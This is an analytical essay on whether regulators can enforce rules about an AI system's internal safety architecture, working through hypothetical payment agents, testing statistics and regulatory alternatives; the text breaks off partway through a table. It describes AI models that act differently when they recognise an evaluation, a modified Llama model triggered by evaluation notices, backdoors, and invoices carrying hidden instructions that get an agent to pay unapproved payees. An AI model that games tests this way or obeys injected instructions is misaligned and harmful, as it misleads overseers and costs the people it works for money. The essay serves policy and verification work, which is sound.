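# Whether regulators can restrict AI deployment by internal safety architecture when behaviour does not reveal it

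## What a rule on internal safety architecture is

An architecture rule is a legal rule that allows or bars the deployment of an AI system according to its internal safety architecture, meaning the parts that exist to keep the system safe and the way they connect. Some of these parts are ordinary code, and others are tendencies that the system acquired in training. Such a rule might require a payment system to contain a component that reviews each payment before the money leaves, or a robot to have a stop control that its planning software cannot switch off.

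*Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures* (Holtman, 2021) uses "cognitive architecture" to mean the set of connected building blocks that take in observations and turn them into actions. A regulator could impose technical requirements on those blocks in powerful AI systems that act in markets. For example, Holtman considers requiring a system to plan with a model of the world that is wrong in a specified way. Such a requirement applies directly to the inside of the system, so a regulator who only watches the system at work may be unable to tell whether the provider (the company that develops the system or puts it on the market) has met it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) lists policymakers, investors and insurers among those who need reliable ways to verify that promised safeguards exist, and to notice when they don't.

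### Same outputs, different construction

A system's behaviour is which outputs it gives for which inputs, and how it is built determines the procedure that gets from one to the other. Logicians distinguish the two, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lambda Calculus* (2012), an entry on a notation for functions, gives a very simple example. One program takes a number and adds one. Another adds two and then subtracts one. Both return 8 when given 7, and they agree on every other number, so testing their outputs cannot tell them apart. Yet they follow different rules, and someone who could watch the longer program run would see it reach 9 before returning 8. If a law required every adding program to contain a subtraction step, only the longer program would comply.

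Another program adds one to every number up to a million but returns zero for anything larger. Testers who try only numbers up to a million will again see no difference between it and the plain adding program, though any larger number would reveal one. Much of the difficulty with architecture rules comes from not knowing whether two systems always agree or only agree on the inputs tested so far.

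Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, argues that the EU AI Act contains no auditable criterion for when two systems in use at the same time count as one system for regulatory purposes. Ferrario proposes comparing their intended function, the commitments their providers have documented (such as accuracy, robustness and fairness), and how well each system meets those commitments. Two systems with different engineering can count as identical under this test, so an architecture rule needs a finer comparison unless the documented commitments include the safeguard.

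### Code around the model and tendencies in the weights

An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as editing files or sending money. It usually consists of a trained model and ordinary software around it. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine how it turns inputs into outputs. A provider can put safeguards in the weights or in the surrounding software.

Safeguards in the software around the model include filters on inputs and outputs, approval steps, and shutdown controls. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a robot agent called Thea that has safeguards of this kind. Before the robot moves, code takes a fresh reading of the space around it, blocks navigation if no direction is clear, and shortens a straight move to the distance the reading allows. These checks are deterministic, and the model's output cannot skip or override them.

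Training can build a safeguard into a model's weights, as a tendency to refuse certain requests. This tendency comes from how a very large number of weights combine, not from any line of code, and it may hold for one wording of a request and fail for another.

The boundary is less clear than it sounds, because a filter can itself be a trained model. For an architecture rule, it probably matters less whether a person wrote the safeguard by hand than whether it is a separate component and whether the model that proposes actions can get around it. As Holtman stresses, though, people can audit the workings of hand-written rules in a way that they could not audit the deep neural networks of 2021.

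### The self-checking decision algorithm

An architecture rule most naturally targets a safeguard called a self-checking decision algorithm, which tests a proposed action against stated conditions before acting and can stop it.

*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) studies a modern version for agents that operate a desktop computer. The agent proposes its next action, such as deleting a folder. A separate model, the guardrail, receives the user's original instruction, the current state of the screen and the proposed action, and labels the action allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe. The guardrail judges the action itself, without any explanation from the agent of what the action is for. If the label is "allowed", the action goes ahead. If not, the system can ask for a revised proposal or stop. A designer also has to decide how many revisions to permit, since an agent could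 otherwise keep proposing bad actions forever. Thea halts the loop after a set number of failures, and the agent can ask the user a question when it is unsure.

Holtman describes an advertising system in which the order of the steps matters. One module lists every advertisement the system could show, a second removes the illegal ones, such as gambling advertisements aimed at minors, and a third then scores the rest for profit. Holtman compares the second module to a company's compliance officer. Because it removes illegal advertisements before scoring, no expected profit, however large, can bring one back. A system that instead subtracted a penalty for illegality from the profit score would lack this property, even though the two designs would usually choose the same advertisement.

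A self-check can also cover more than one action at a time. In *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents* (Costantini, 2024), agents check that if certain events have happened, a stated property holds during a given interval. If it doesn't, the agent takes a countermeasure, which can include replacing one of its own software components. The checks run during operation because an agent that learns, or that meets unfamiliar agents, can end up in situations its designers never verified.

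Someone can test a self-check without putting anything at risk. In a scenario from *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026), a nuclear inspector asks a rover why it cannot go to a waypoint that is too close to a storage drum. The rover's software does a dry run of the instruction and reports why it would fail. This test is useful, but the report is still an output, and a rover with no self-check could produce the same words if its developers had trained it to give the right explanation.

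### A hypothetical case: three payment agents

Suppose a regulator lets an AI payment agent operate only if every planned payment passes an independent check that can block it. "Independent" here means that the model planning the payments can neither alter the check nor route a payment around it. The rule and the systems below are hypothetical, but companies are already building payment cards for AI agents. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026), a payments trade press article, points out that an agent can stay within a card's spending limit and still exceed its purchasing authority. A spending limit would therefore not replace the check.

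The regulator's test suite sends each agent a few hundred invoices. Most are in order. The rest should not be paid, for example because they are duplicates, exceed the company's limit, or come from payees not on the approved list.

System A has a working check that compares its model's planned payments with the ledger and blocks duplicates.

System B has no check. Its provider trained the model to refuse the kinds of payment that tests usually contain, and it refuses all of them on the test suite.

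In system C, every payment goes through a component that is supposed to stop bad payments but approves everything. The model in system C has learned the same refusals as the model in system B, so no bad payment reaches that component during the tests.

All three systems pass, but B and C break the rule. C is harder for an inspector to catch because its diagram looks just like A's. Anyone who asked only whether a check exists would let C through.

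Real checks tend to fall somewhere between A and C. The best guardrail that Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan tested judged 79.9% of 324 proposed actions correctly. They also ran an agent on 45 full tasks with added hazards. The agent completed 37.8% of the tasks unsafely without a guardrail and 33.3% with the best one, a difference of about two tasks. The share it completed safely stayed at 62.2%. So that guardrail is present and connected and can block an action, but it doesn't make the agent much safer. Whether a provider could call it a working check would depend on how demanding the rule was.

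### The objection that an unseen difference cannot matter

One could reasonably ask why the regulator should care how system B works inside. People lose money when an agent makes a bad payment, and if B never makes one, the missing check has hurt nobody.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block attributes to Michael Dummett a general form of this thought, the view that internal processing is relevant to a system's mental states only as far as it affects the system's actual and potential behaviour. But Block argues that two systems could match in all their actual and potential behaviour while only one of them was intelligent. His argument rests on an imagined machine that answers questions as an intelligent person would, but by looking up replies in an enormous stored list of sensible conversations. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, holds that the verdict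 that the machine lacks intelligence depends on its linguistic behaviour, not on the nature of its internal processes.

A safety regulator doesn't need to take a side on intelligence and can concede Dummett's point entirely, because harm comes through behaviour. If systems A and B gave the same outputs for every input they could ever meet, a rule that admitted A and barred B would protect no one, and would be as pointless as the law requiring a subtraction step. Block, who insists that internal processing matters, accepts something similar. If Martians behaved just as humans do but had very different psychological mechanisms, he thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that reason. An architecture rule therefore has a safety purpose only if the difference in construction would change behaviour on some input the systems could meet.

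The concession is small, because potential behaviour covers far more than a test suite does. The suite contained a few hundred invoices, but in use the agent will sooner or later meet something rare, such as a duplicate invoice in a different currency. The provider will also update the model, and an update may weaken the refusals that system B depends on while leaving the separate check in system A unchanged. Some people will attack the agent. A fraudster could hide a sentence in an invoice telling the model to treat the payee as approved. If this works, system A still looks the payee up in the approved list and blocks the payment. System B has no further check to stop it, and system C approves it.

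Similarly, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that tests that look only at outputs are unreliable for finding failures that ordinary test sets miss, including backdoors (hidden triggers that switch on bad behaviour). Developers who know the tests can also change a model's outputs on the test cases while leaving the underlying flaw in place, which is more or less how system B came about. Better tests could narrow this gap, but how far is a separate question.

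The answer requires whoever writes the rule to name cases that the check would catch and the tests would miss. The foreign-currency duplicate is not such a case if system A's check compares only the amounts, because it then gets past system A as well. If they can't name any such cases, the objection stands, and the rule is a preference for one style of engineering.

### Kinds of access

What a regulator can learn about the three payment agents depends on its access to them. Black-box access lets a regulator only send inputs to a system and see its outputs. White-box access lets it examine the system's weights and internal computations. Outside-the-box access, a term Casper and colleagues introduced, lets it see documents, code, data and records about how the provider built and runs the system.

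The literature calls intermediate levels of access grey-box, such as seeing the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. Brundage and colleagues order the levels as black-, grey- and white-box, each including the one before, and treat outside-the-box access as separate. A regulator could therefore have access to the company's files but not to the model, or the reverse.

Regulators mostly start without access to a model's internals. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) gives an external regulator as a typical example of an investigator with black-box access, who needs the cooperation of whoever holds the model to get further. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, because evidence from queries certainly comes from the system under audit, the company doesn't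 have to expose its proprietary technology, and the same audit keeps working when the internal mechanism changes. They accept that black-box access will not be enough in every context. The last advantage is a problem for an architecture rule, because a regulator cannot identify a system's mechanism with an audit that works the same way whatever the mechanism is.

An examiner with deeper access could remove the check from system C, give it a duplicate invoice directly, and watch it approve the invoice. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) counts this kind of separate testing of safety classifiers as white-box access. But if the check is ordinary code, it is part of the source code, which both Casper and colleagues and Brundage and colleagues class as outside-the-box. A regulator who obtained only the weights of system A's model could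 miss the system's check.

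## Finding out whether behavioural tests could settle the matter

Regulators have good reason to enforce a rule by testing when they can, since tests need no access to a provider's code or weights. Tests are good at proving that something is wrong. If a rule requires a payment agent to have a check that stops duplicate payments, and the agent pays the same invoice twice, the regulator can tell that it breaks the rule without inspecting its internals. A clean test record is weaker evidence, but it can set an upper limit on how often the system fails.

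### What a clean record proves

If a system fails on a proportion p of cases, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. A system with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in about 95% or more of test runs of this size, which is why statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the formula to surgeons who had not yet seen a given complication, provided they had operated on more than 30 patients.

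For the payment agents, the test cases that matter are the invoices an agent should refuse. If an agent refuses all 60 such invoices in a test suite, the tester can rule out a failure rate above 5%, or one bad invoice paid in every 20. That is a weak guarantee for a company's bank account. To rule out a rate above one in a million, the tester would need about three million bad invoices, and the agent would have to refuse them all.

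The calculation assumes that the test cases resemble the ones the system will handle in use, and that the system does not react to being tested. The cases also have to be independent, so three million copies of one duplicate invoice with the dates changed count as far fewer than three million trials.

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* that nobody can currently know whether a benchmark of any size indicates how a deep learning system will behave in future use. A car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h will also protect them at lower speeds, because physics links speed to force. No comparable theory links a model's answers on a benchmark to its answers elsewhere. They imagine a talking toy that refuses every dangerous request in a test, but only because each of those requests happens to contain the word "help".

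This goes too far. A pollster doesn't need a theory of voting to estimate an election result from a random sample, and testers could estimate the toy's failure rate in the same way from a random sample of children's real requests. But Stanovsky and colleagues are right about inputs from outside the sampled population, which include fraudsters' invoices. Fraudsters search for an invoice on which the agent fails, and once they find one, it doesn't matter that only one in a million would have worked.

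The check in system A supplies a small part of the missing theory. Its payee lookup doesn't depend on the invoice's wording, so a tester can generalise from a few blocked payments to many others. But the regulator has to know that the check exists and that every payment goes through it, and the tests don't establish either.

### Very low failure rates

Engineers were debating the limits of testing long before AI agents became a concern. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the requirement that critical systems in civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with a 30-year lifetime would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure.

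An observer who starts with no view about a program's reliability and watches it run for some period without failing should give even odds that it will last for another period of the same length. So anyone who wants even odds of a billion hours without failure must first watch the program run for a billion hours without failing. Fixing bugs along the way has limited benefit, because the frequent bugs show up first and the rare ones remain. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

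In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or about one failure every ten billion hours on average. A tester running one copy would wait an average of about 1.14 million years to see a single failure, and a tester running 10,000 copies would wait about 114 years. A reliable estimate would take longer because it requires more than one failure.

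Payment agents may be an exception. A flight control system handles ten or more inputs every second, but Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system received only one input a month, and testers could try each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time would be 16 days. A payment agent acts only when an invoice arrives, and testers can run many copies of it. If it takes ten seconds per invoice, one copy would need nearly a year to process three million invoices, but 1,000 copies would finish in about eight hours. A regulator might also tolerate a failure rate far higher than one in a million.

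In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which looks back at their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini accept that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. They add that they never meant to set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The remaining doubts are whether the test set-up is faithful and whether the procedure for marking answers right or wrong is reliable. With invoices, it is hard to achieve both. If testers make the bad invoices themselves, they know the right answers, but the invoices may not look much like real ones. If they use real invoices, someone has to work out which of them the agent should have refused.

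What can be concluded from tests also depends on what the observer believed beforehand. According to Littlewood and Strigini, someone who tests a system for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that it has even odds of running a million hours without failure must have more or less believed that already. Knowing how the system works inside is an obvious source for such a belief, and this is probably the best statistical argument for examining its internals. But the belief needs strong support. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, if a development method has produced five successful products out of five, and nothing else is known about it, the next product still has a one in seven chance of falling short.

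### What tests cannot separate

These calculations all assume that the system behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) drops this assumption and asks what tests can then identify. The paper is about alignment, roughly whether a system holds to its intended aims and constraints, but the argument also applies to architecture. The argument uses five ideas.

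- An evaluation regime is a finite testing procedure. It fixes which interactions the tester can observe, out of all the interactions that the system could ever have. For the payment agents, these are the exchanges over a few hundred invoices.
- A hypothesis is a complete account of how the system would act in every possible interaction. For each action a, it gives a probability π(a | h, z) that depends on the history h so far and on any other signal z that the system can observe.
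- Two hypotheses are behaviourally equivalent under a regime if they give the same probability to every possible set of test results. They may still disagree about what happens outside the tests.
- A system is evaluation-aware if its actions depend on a signal that carries information about whether a test is under way. It doesn't need to have anything like the thought "this is a test". If test invoices tended to have round totals, and the agent were more careful with round totals, that would be enough.
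- The indistinguishability set contains every hypothesis that is behaviourally equivalent to the true one. If it has more than one member, the test results cannot show which member is true.

The theorem assumes that the tester observes only a finite part of the possible interactions, that the hypotheses include systems whose behaviour can depend on the signal, and that two different hypotheses agree on everything the tester observes but differ elsewhere. So no test under these conditions can tell those two hypotheses apart.

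At each step of each tested interaction, each action has the same probability under both hypotheses. Multiplying these probabilities gives the same probability for each whole interaction, and therefore for each set of results. Any verdict based on the results is therefore equally likely under both hypotheses.

The result depends almost entirely on the last assumption, because if two systems agree on every test and differ elsewhere, the tests can't separate them. The adding program that goes wrong only above a million meets this assumption without any evaluation awareness. Santos-Grueiro presents the result as conditional, not as a universal impossibility, so its importance depends on how often real systems meet the assumptions. Evaluation awareness matters because it explains why more tests of the same recognisable kind don't help.

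The theorem also doesn't invalidate the 3/n bound, because a tester can put an upper limit on a system's failure rate without the harder task of identifying which system it is. The bound is invalid only if the system behaves differently in the tests than in use.

A simulation in the paper shows how badly test results can mislead when deployment differs from testing. An agent has to cross a grid without touching lava. Blue guardrails always mark the safe path in the test layouts, but they are present only half the time in deployment. One agent avoids lava everywhere. Another avoids it when there are plenty of guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. Over 100,000 simulated test runs, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In deployment, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.381%. The 3/n calculation would not have protected against this, because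 it wrongly assumes here that deployment resembles testing.

Santos-Grueiro also demonstrated the effect in Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model. A deliberately modified version gave one prescribed answer when the prompt included a standard notice that it was under evaluation, and a different one when the notice was that it was in use. It did this 100% of the time on prompts it had not seen before. So a real language model can have a perfect test record that gives no information about how it behaves in deployment.

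When the notices were reworded, the model gave the prescribed answer in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases. Most of this drop came from the roughly two thirds of cases in which the model gave neither the answer meant for evaluation nor the one meant for deployment. Santos-Grueiro instead treats the drop as a measure of how uncertain the model's underlying policy is. When the reworded notice indicated an evaluation, the model never gave the deployment answer. The demonstration therefore proves that such systems can exist, but provides little evidence of how a subtler one would behave.

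### How often leading models recognise a test

The theorem would matter less if current models couldn't tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell which of 746 transcripts came from evaluations and which from real use. It scored them by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model tested from each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families did best in its family, and Claude Opus 4.6, now several releases old, scored highest overall.

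These figures measure whether models can recognise a test when asked. Li and colleagues treat this as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted, but that assumes the models answered honestly, which was not tested. The real conversations also came from public sources, so they may not match any one provider's traffic.

A regulator most needs to know whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic reports on this for its Claude models in the system cards that accompany its releases. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator used tools that read the model's internal activity to review transcripts from an automated audit, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that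 this shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The figure is probably also relevant to the publicly available Claude Fable 5.2, since *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, with extra safeguards on Fable.

As cheema complains, the system card gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. A model that suspects a test might be more careful than usual. It might also behave worse, as Li and colleagues point out, because it thinks its actions have no real consequences. There is some evidence that suspicion makes models more careful. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic adjusted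 the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 so that it expressed less suspicion of being tested. In some cases the model became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. A regulator who knew only that model's ordinary test results would have thought it somewhat safer than it was.

Reading what a model writes while it works does not reliably reveal whether it has recognised a test. Anthropic says in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model's awareness of evaluations is significant and not always put into words. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studied six smaller models whose weights anyone can download, and also found a gap between their internal representations and what they said.

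It is unclear how far this applies to invoices. *Evaluation Awareness*, a web summary of the system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports internal signs that the model suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts. The clear cases in which the model said so came mainly from extreme scenarios, such as telling it that a misaligned AI had stolen it, or from scenarios that hinted at testing. Routine invoices may give a model less reason to suspect a test. But a tester's invoices come from suppliers with no trading history and lead to no real bank transfer, and an agent with access to the ledger could notice both.

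### How far better testing narrows the gap

Regulators could write better tests, and in crude cases this works. If a tester in the lava simulation had removed the guardrails from half the layouts, the second agent would have had less than a one in 700 chance of surviving ten runs. Rewording the notices also exposed the modified Llama model, because it started giving answers in the wrong form. An indistinguishability set is specific to one regime, so a tester can shrink it by changing the regime.

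But testers have to vary the signal that the model uses to recognise a test. A provider that wants to pass without complying will prefer a signal that testers are unlikely to think of, as Volkswagen did when it programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests. Even an honest provider may not know which signals its model has picked up.

Tests can also be made more realistic. One method that Li and colleagues examined takes a real conversation, deletes the model's last reply and has another model write a new one. This does not remove the original model's traces, which affect how test-like a transcript seems. Even after the researchers replaced up to nine messages, the original model's identity still explained 8 to 11% of the variation in the scores. They recommend using conversations from the same family of models, but a regulator usually can't get these without the provider's help, and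 a provider releasing its first product doesn't have any.

Santos-Grueiro gives a formula for how much a system's behaviour can differ between testing and use. Let I be the information, in natural units, that the system's observations carry about which of the two it is in. The probability of any action can then differ between them by at most √(2I). If I is 0.005, the difference is at most ten percentage points. Making tests hard to recognise therefore rules out a drastic change of behaviour like the one in the lava simulation, but it does much less to rule out rare failures. Guaranteeing a difference of no more than one in a million would require I to be about half a trillionth, which nobody could measure. The formula can't rule out misbehaviour when I is larger, though the system may still behave well.

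Testing after deployment removes more of the problem. A regulator could sample the agent's real payments, or slip bad invoices into its live work and cancel any resulting payment before the money leaves. Most of the cases are then real use, so the agent has far fewer clues that it is being tested, and the 3/n bound is at its most trustworthy. But the system is already operating, so the regulator learns about some failures from the people who lost money. The evidence can also go out of date, because the provider can change the model. Littlewood and Strigini likewise note that a fix to ordinary software can introduce a new fault, and that confidence returns only after another long run without failures.

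In their later article, Littlewood and Strigini suggest that society could openly accept a weaker requirement for some systems when they first enter service. For payment agents, that might mean a low cap on each payment until they have a long enough record in live use. Littlewood and Strigini regard this as a political decision about acceptable risk, which seems right. Openly accepting a weaker requirement is also more honest than claiming a guarantee that the test record can't support.

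### Deciding whether tests are enough

For any particular rule, a regulator could work through four steps.

1. List the cases that the safeguard must catch, and set the highest failure rate the rule will tolerate on them. Dividing three by that rate gives the number of clean trials needed. If nobody can run and mark that many, tests won't settle the matter.
2. Ask who chooses the inputs in use. A random sample of past cases can stand in for ordinary business, but it can't stand in for an attacker.
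3. Look for signs that the system reacts to being tested, by changing the features that might give a test away and by comparing test results with live ones.
4. Ask whether a system that passed all this without the safeguard would be acceptable. If it would, the regulator can drop the architecture requirement and set a limit on failures instead.

Suppose the regulator of the three payment agents is worried only about honest mistakes and will tolerate an agent paying one in every 10,000 bad invoices. The test needs 30,000 bad invoices, which companies' archives might supply. At ten seconds per invoice, one copy of the agent could process them in under four days. Systems B and C might do badly, since real archives contain stranger invoices than test suites do. If they pass, and their records in live use are consistent with the test results, the regulator has no good reason to prefer system A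 for this purpose.

Fraud is different because testing for it fails at the second step. Testers can play the fraudster and hide instructions in invoices. If one of these gets system B or C to pay someone who is not on the approved list, the testers can prove the breach without seeing any code, because no working check stood between the model and the bank. If none of them works, the result is the same as for system A, and the testers can't tell whether B's training happened to hold against the attacks they tried or whether a check would also stop attacks they didn't try. The regulator therefore needs evidence from inside system A to clear it.

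## Choosing between a rule on architecture and other kinds of rule

The regulator may not need a rule about system A's internal architecture, even if tests can't show that the system resists fraud. The aim is to stop companies losing money, and a law could do that by punishing bad outcomes, restricting the jobs that companies give to agents, regulating how providers work, or putting the safeguard somewhere easier to test. With any of these, the regulator would need to find out less about how a system works inside.

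### Outcomes and liability

An outcome rule limits the harm that a system may cause and penalises a provider that exceeds the limit. Liability makes the provider compensate whoever lost money. Both require a regulator or court to observe the harm and trace it to the system, but they let the provider build the system however it likes.

This approach is attractive because a provider knows far more about its product than any official will, so it can choose safeguards better, and it will choose carefully if it bears the cost of failure. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2025) describes the ideal case. Let Π be the firm's profit and U the benefit to society as the regulator measures it. A regulator who could impose any penalty would charge Π − U, leaving the firm with U. The firm would then want the same outcome as the regulator, and nobody would need to examine its algorithm.

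Real penalties fall short of this. Harm can be hard to measure, and a firm can't pay out more than it has. A start-up with $2 million in the bank has too little reason to worry about a $50 million fraud. Outcomes also depend partly on luck, as Gillis and colleagues stress. If no fraudster tries system B, its provider pays nothing, however easy the agent is to fool. Light penalties therefore leave too much harm, while heavy ones can deter a cautious firm from offering a useful product.

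Liability probably suits payment agents better than it suits most dangerous technology, because money can more or less make up for lost money. Under strict liability, the provider pays however careful it was, so a court can ignore the agent's internals. Under a negligence rule, the court has to decide whether the provider took reasonable care. The victim's lawyers will want to know whether anything was checking the payments, so the question of what system B contains still comes up, but after the loss.

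### Limits on use

A regulator could instead license an agent for particular jobs, such as paying existing suppliers up to $500 at a time. In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue that permission should always be for a specific use, because a model can be good at one task and bad at a very similar one. They cite a field experiment in which AI helped consultants with many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to solve one complex problem.

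They also argue against making knowledge of a model's internals the decisive test for deployment. Hospitals let surgeons operate without a theory of how surgeons' brains work, and rely instead on exams, monitoring, malpractice claims and the power to withdraw a licence. Under their scheme, an AI system gets permission only if it meets all six requirements: a defined use, outputs that someone can check independently, monitoring, a named responsible party, a route of appeal, and a procedure for withdrawing permission.

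The comparison with surgeons is weaker than it looks, because a surgeon's blind spot affects only that surgeon's patients, while every copy of a model has the same blind spot and a fraudster who finds it can exploit it wherever the model is used. The argument is also weaker against a narrow architecture rule than against a demand to understand the whole model, because an inspector can confirm that system A looks up each payee without knowing how its model reads an invoice.

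To enforce limits on use, a regulator has to observe what customers do with a system. That takes less expertise than examining weights, but there are far more customers than providers. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes a Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required impact assessments wherever AI materially affected people's access to jobs or services. Read literally, the bill might have covered a small business that posted a job advertisement on social media, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the post.

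Nobody can list every use of a general-purpose system in advance. HealthExec's *4 points crucial to the nimble regulation of GenAI* summarises a report by Bronwyn Howell of the American Enterprise Institute, who argues for use-specific rules on this basis. In her view, risk management can't prevent harms that nobody can forecast, so some harm is inevitable while society learns about each application. That seems acceptable for a $500 payment, but not for a system whose first serious failure could be a disaster. Customers can also do little about a flaw that a model acquired in training.

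### Duties on the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate the companies that build the most advanced systems. Their sample law covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. The requirements could range from risk disclosure to intensive supervision like that of nuclear power plants.

One argument for regulating companies rather than models is that companies change more slowly. California's SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI's o1-mini, released the same year, almost certainly fell below that threshold, yet it outperformed many leading models at coding and mathematics. Some risks, such as a spy on the staff, don't come from a model. A law that applied only to models with a known dangerous property would also give developers a reason not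 to look for that property. A badly designed architecture rule could discourage testing in the same way, since a provider that tests its own safety check thoroughly may find out that it is breaking the law.

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue for management-based regulation, which requires each firm to identify its own risks, plan for them, check the results and revise the plan. It works for industries where firms differ too much for one technical rule to suit them all. Coglianese and Crum cite studies that found less toxic air pollution in US states that required factories to plan how to prevent it, and less foodborne illness after food producers faced similar requirements.

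The regulator needs to examine a company's spending, records and procedures, which is much easier than reading weights. But a provider can have good records and still sell system C. Its files could contain a list of fraud risks, a design with a payment check and the minutes of the meeting that approved it, while the check itself lets everything through. A process that made engineers test the check separately would catch this, so whether the rule works depends largely on what the process includes. Researchers could measure whether the duties worked in the pollution and food cases, but a fall in rare frauds would be much harder to measure.

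A spending threshold also misses smaller firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts could deal with companies that split their spending between subsidiaries, but they worry more that dangerous capabilities will spread to developers below the threshold. A firm that sells payment agents may never spend close to $1 billion, and Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal does not cover narrow systems anyway.

### Safeguards outside the model

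Suppose the law required banks to hold any payment ordered by an AI agent until they had matched the payee against a list the customer filed separately. A regulator could test compliance by ordering payments to accounts not on the list. The bank doesn't read the invoice, so a sentence hidden there can't affect its decision. The safeguard works the same way for systems A, B and C, so no inspector has to tell them apart.

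Where such a safeguard is possible, a regulator seems to have little reason to inspect the agent instead. The regulator only has to confirm that the bank blocks bad payments and that the agent has no other way to pay, such as a company card.

The weakness is that the bank has less information than the agent. It sees a payee and an amount but not the company's ledger, so it can't tell a duplicate payment from payment for a second order at the same price. The customer could send the bank more information, but then the bank would be running something like system A's check, which someone would likewise need to verify. Other kinds of harm don't pass through an intermediary that could check for them, as when a chatbot gives bad medical advice directly to a patient.

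### Simple models or audited complex ones

None of these comparisons gives a general test for when a regulator should restrict how a system works inside. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) derives one for a closely related choice between allowing only simple models and allowing complex models but auditing them.

In their model, a lender uses each applicant's file to predict how likely that person is to repay. Let L be the lender's preferred prediction, which is the most accurate one, and R the regulator's. They may differ because, for example, the regulator wants a smaller gap in scores between ethnic groups. The regulator's loss is the average squared difference between R and the model the lender actually uses. The regulator can't take in a complex model as a whole, so an explainer summarises it by fitting a weighted sum of a few variables to its scores, and the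 regulator reads the weights.

The regulator moves first and has two options.

- **Allow only simple models.** The lender must use a weighted sum of a few variables. The regulator can read every weight, and so in effect sets them all. What the regulator loses is whatever part of R a weighted sum of those variables can't reproduce.
- **Allow complex models and audit them.** The lender may use any model whose summary has the weights that the regulator demands. The lender complies on the summary and does as it likes with everything else. What the regulator loses is whatever part of the disagreement, L − R, the summary fails to capture.

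If s stands for the variables in the audit summary and t for those in the simple model, auditing is better for the regulator exactly when

min over b of E[(L − R − b·s)²] < min over c of E[(R − c·t)²].

Here E is the average over applicants, and b and c are the weights. If the inequality is reversed, simple models are better. This happens when the disagreement between lender and regulator is harder to summarise than the regulator's ideal model.

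Suppose the regulator can follow only how a model treats past defaults. The lender also wants to add ten points to the score of anyone with a home-equity credit line, which is unrelated to past defaults, and the regulator thinks six points would be right. Banning the variable would make the difference between applicants with and without a credit line wrong by six points, while allowing it would make the difference wrong by four, so the regulator should allow it. If the regulator thought three points would be right, the error would be three points with a ban and seven without, so the ban would be better.

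The two sides might also agree on the right prediction for every person but care about different people, as when a hospital buys a diagnostic tool designed for other patients. Restricting the tool to simple models then only does harm, because an accurate complex model serves both groups of patients.

Blattner and colleagues tested the theory on about 300,000 US credit files. They trained the models on 80% of the files and measured the results on the rest. The complex models were boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, and used 518 variables. The simple models and the audit summaries used five. A general explainer picked the five variables that best predicted repayment. A targeted explainer picked the five that best predicted whether an applicant belonged to a minority group, because that was the source of the disagreement. The simulated lender approved anyone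 whose predicted chance of repayment was at least 85%.

| Model | Gap in approval rates (percentage points) | Gap in average scores (percentage points) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, no regulation | 4.55 | 10.13 | 0.0934 |
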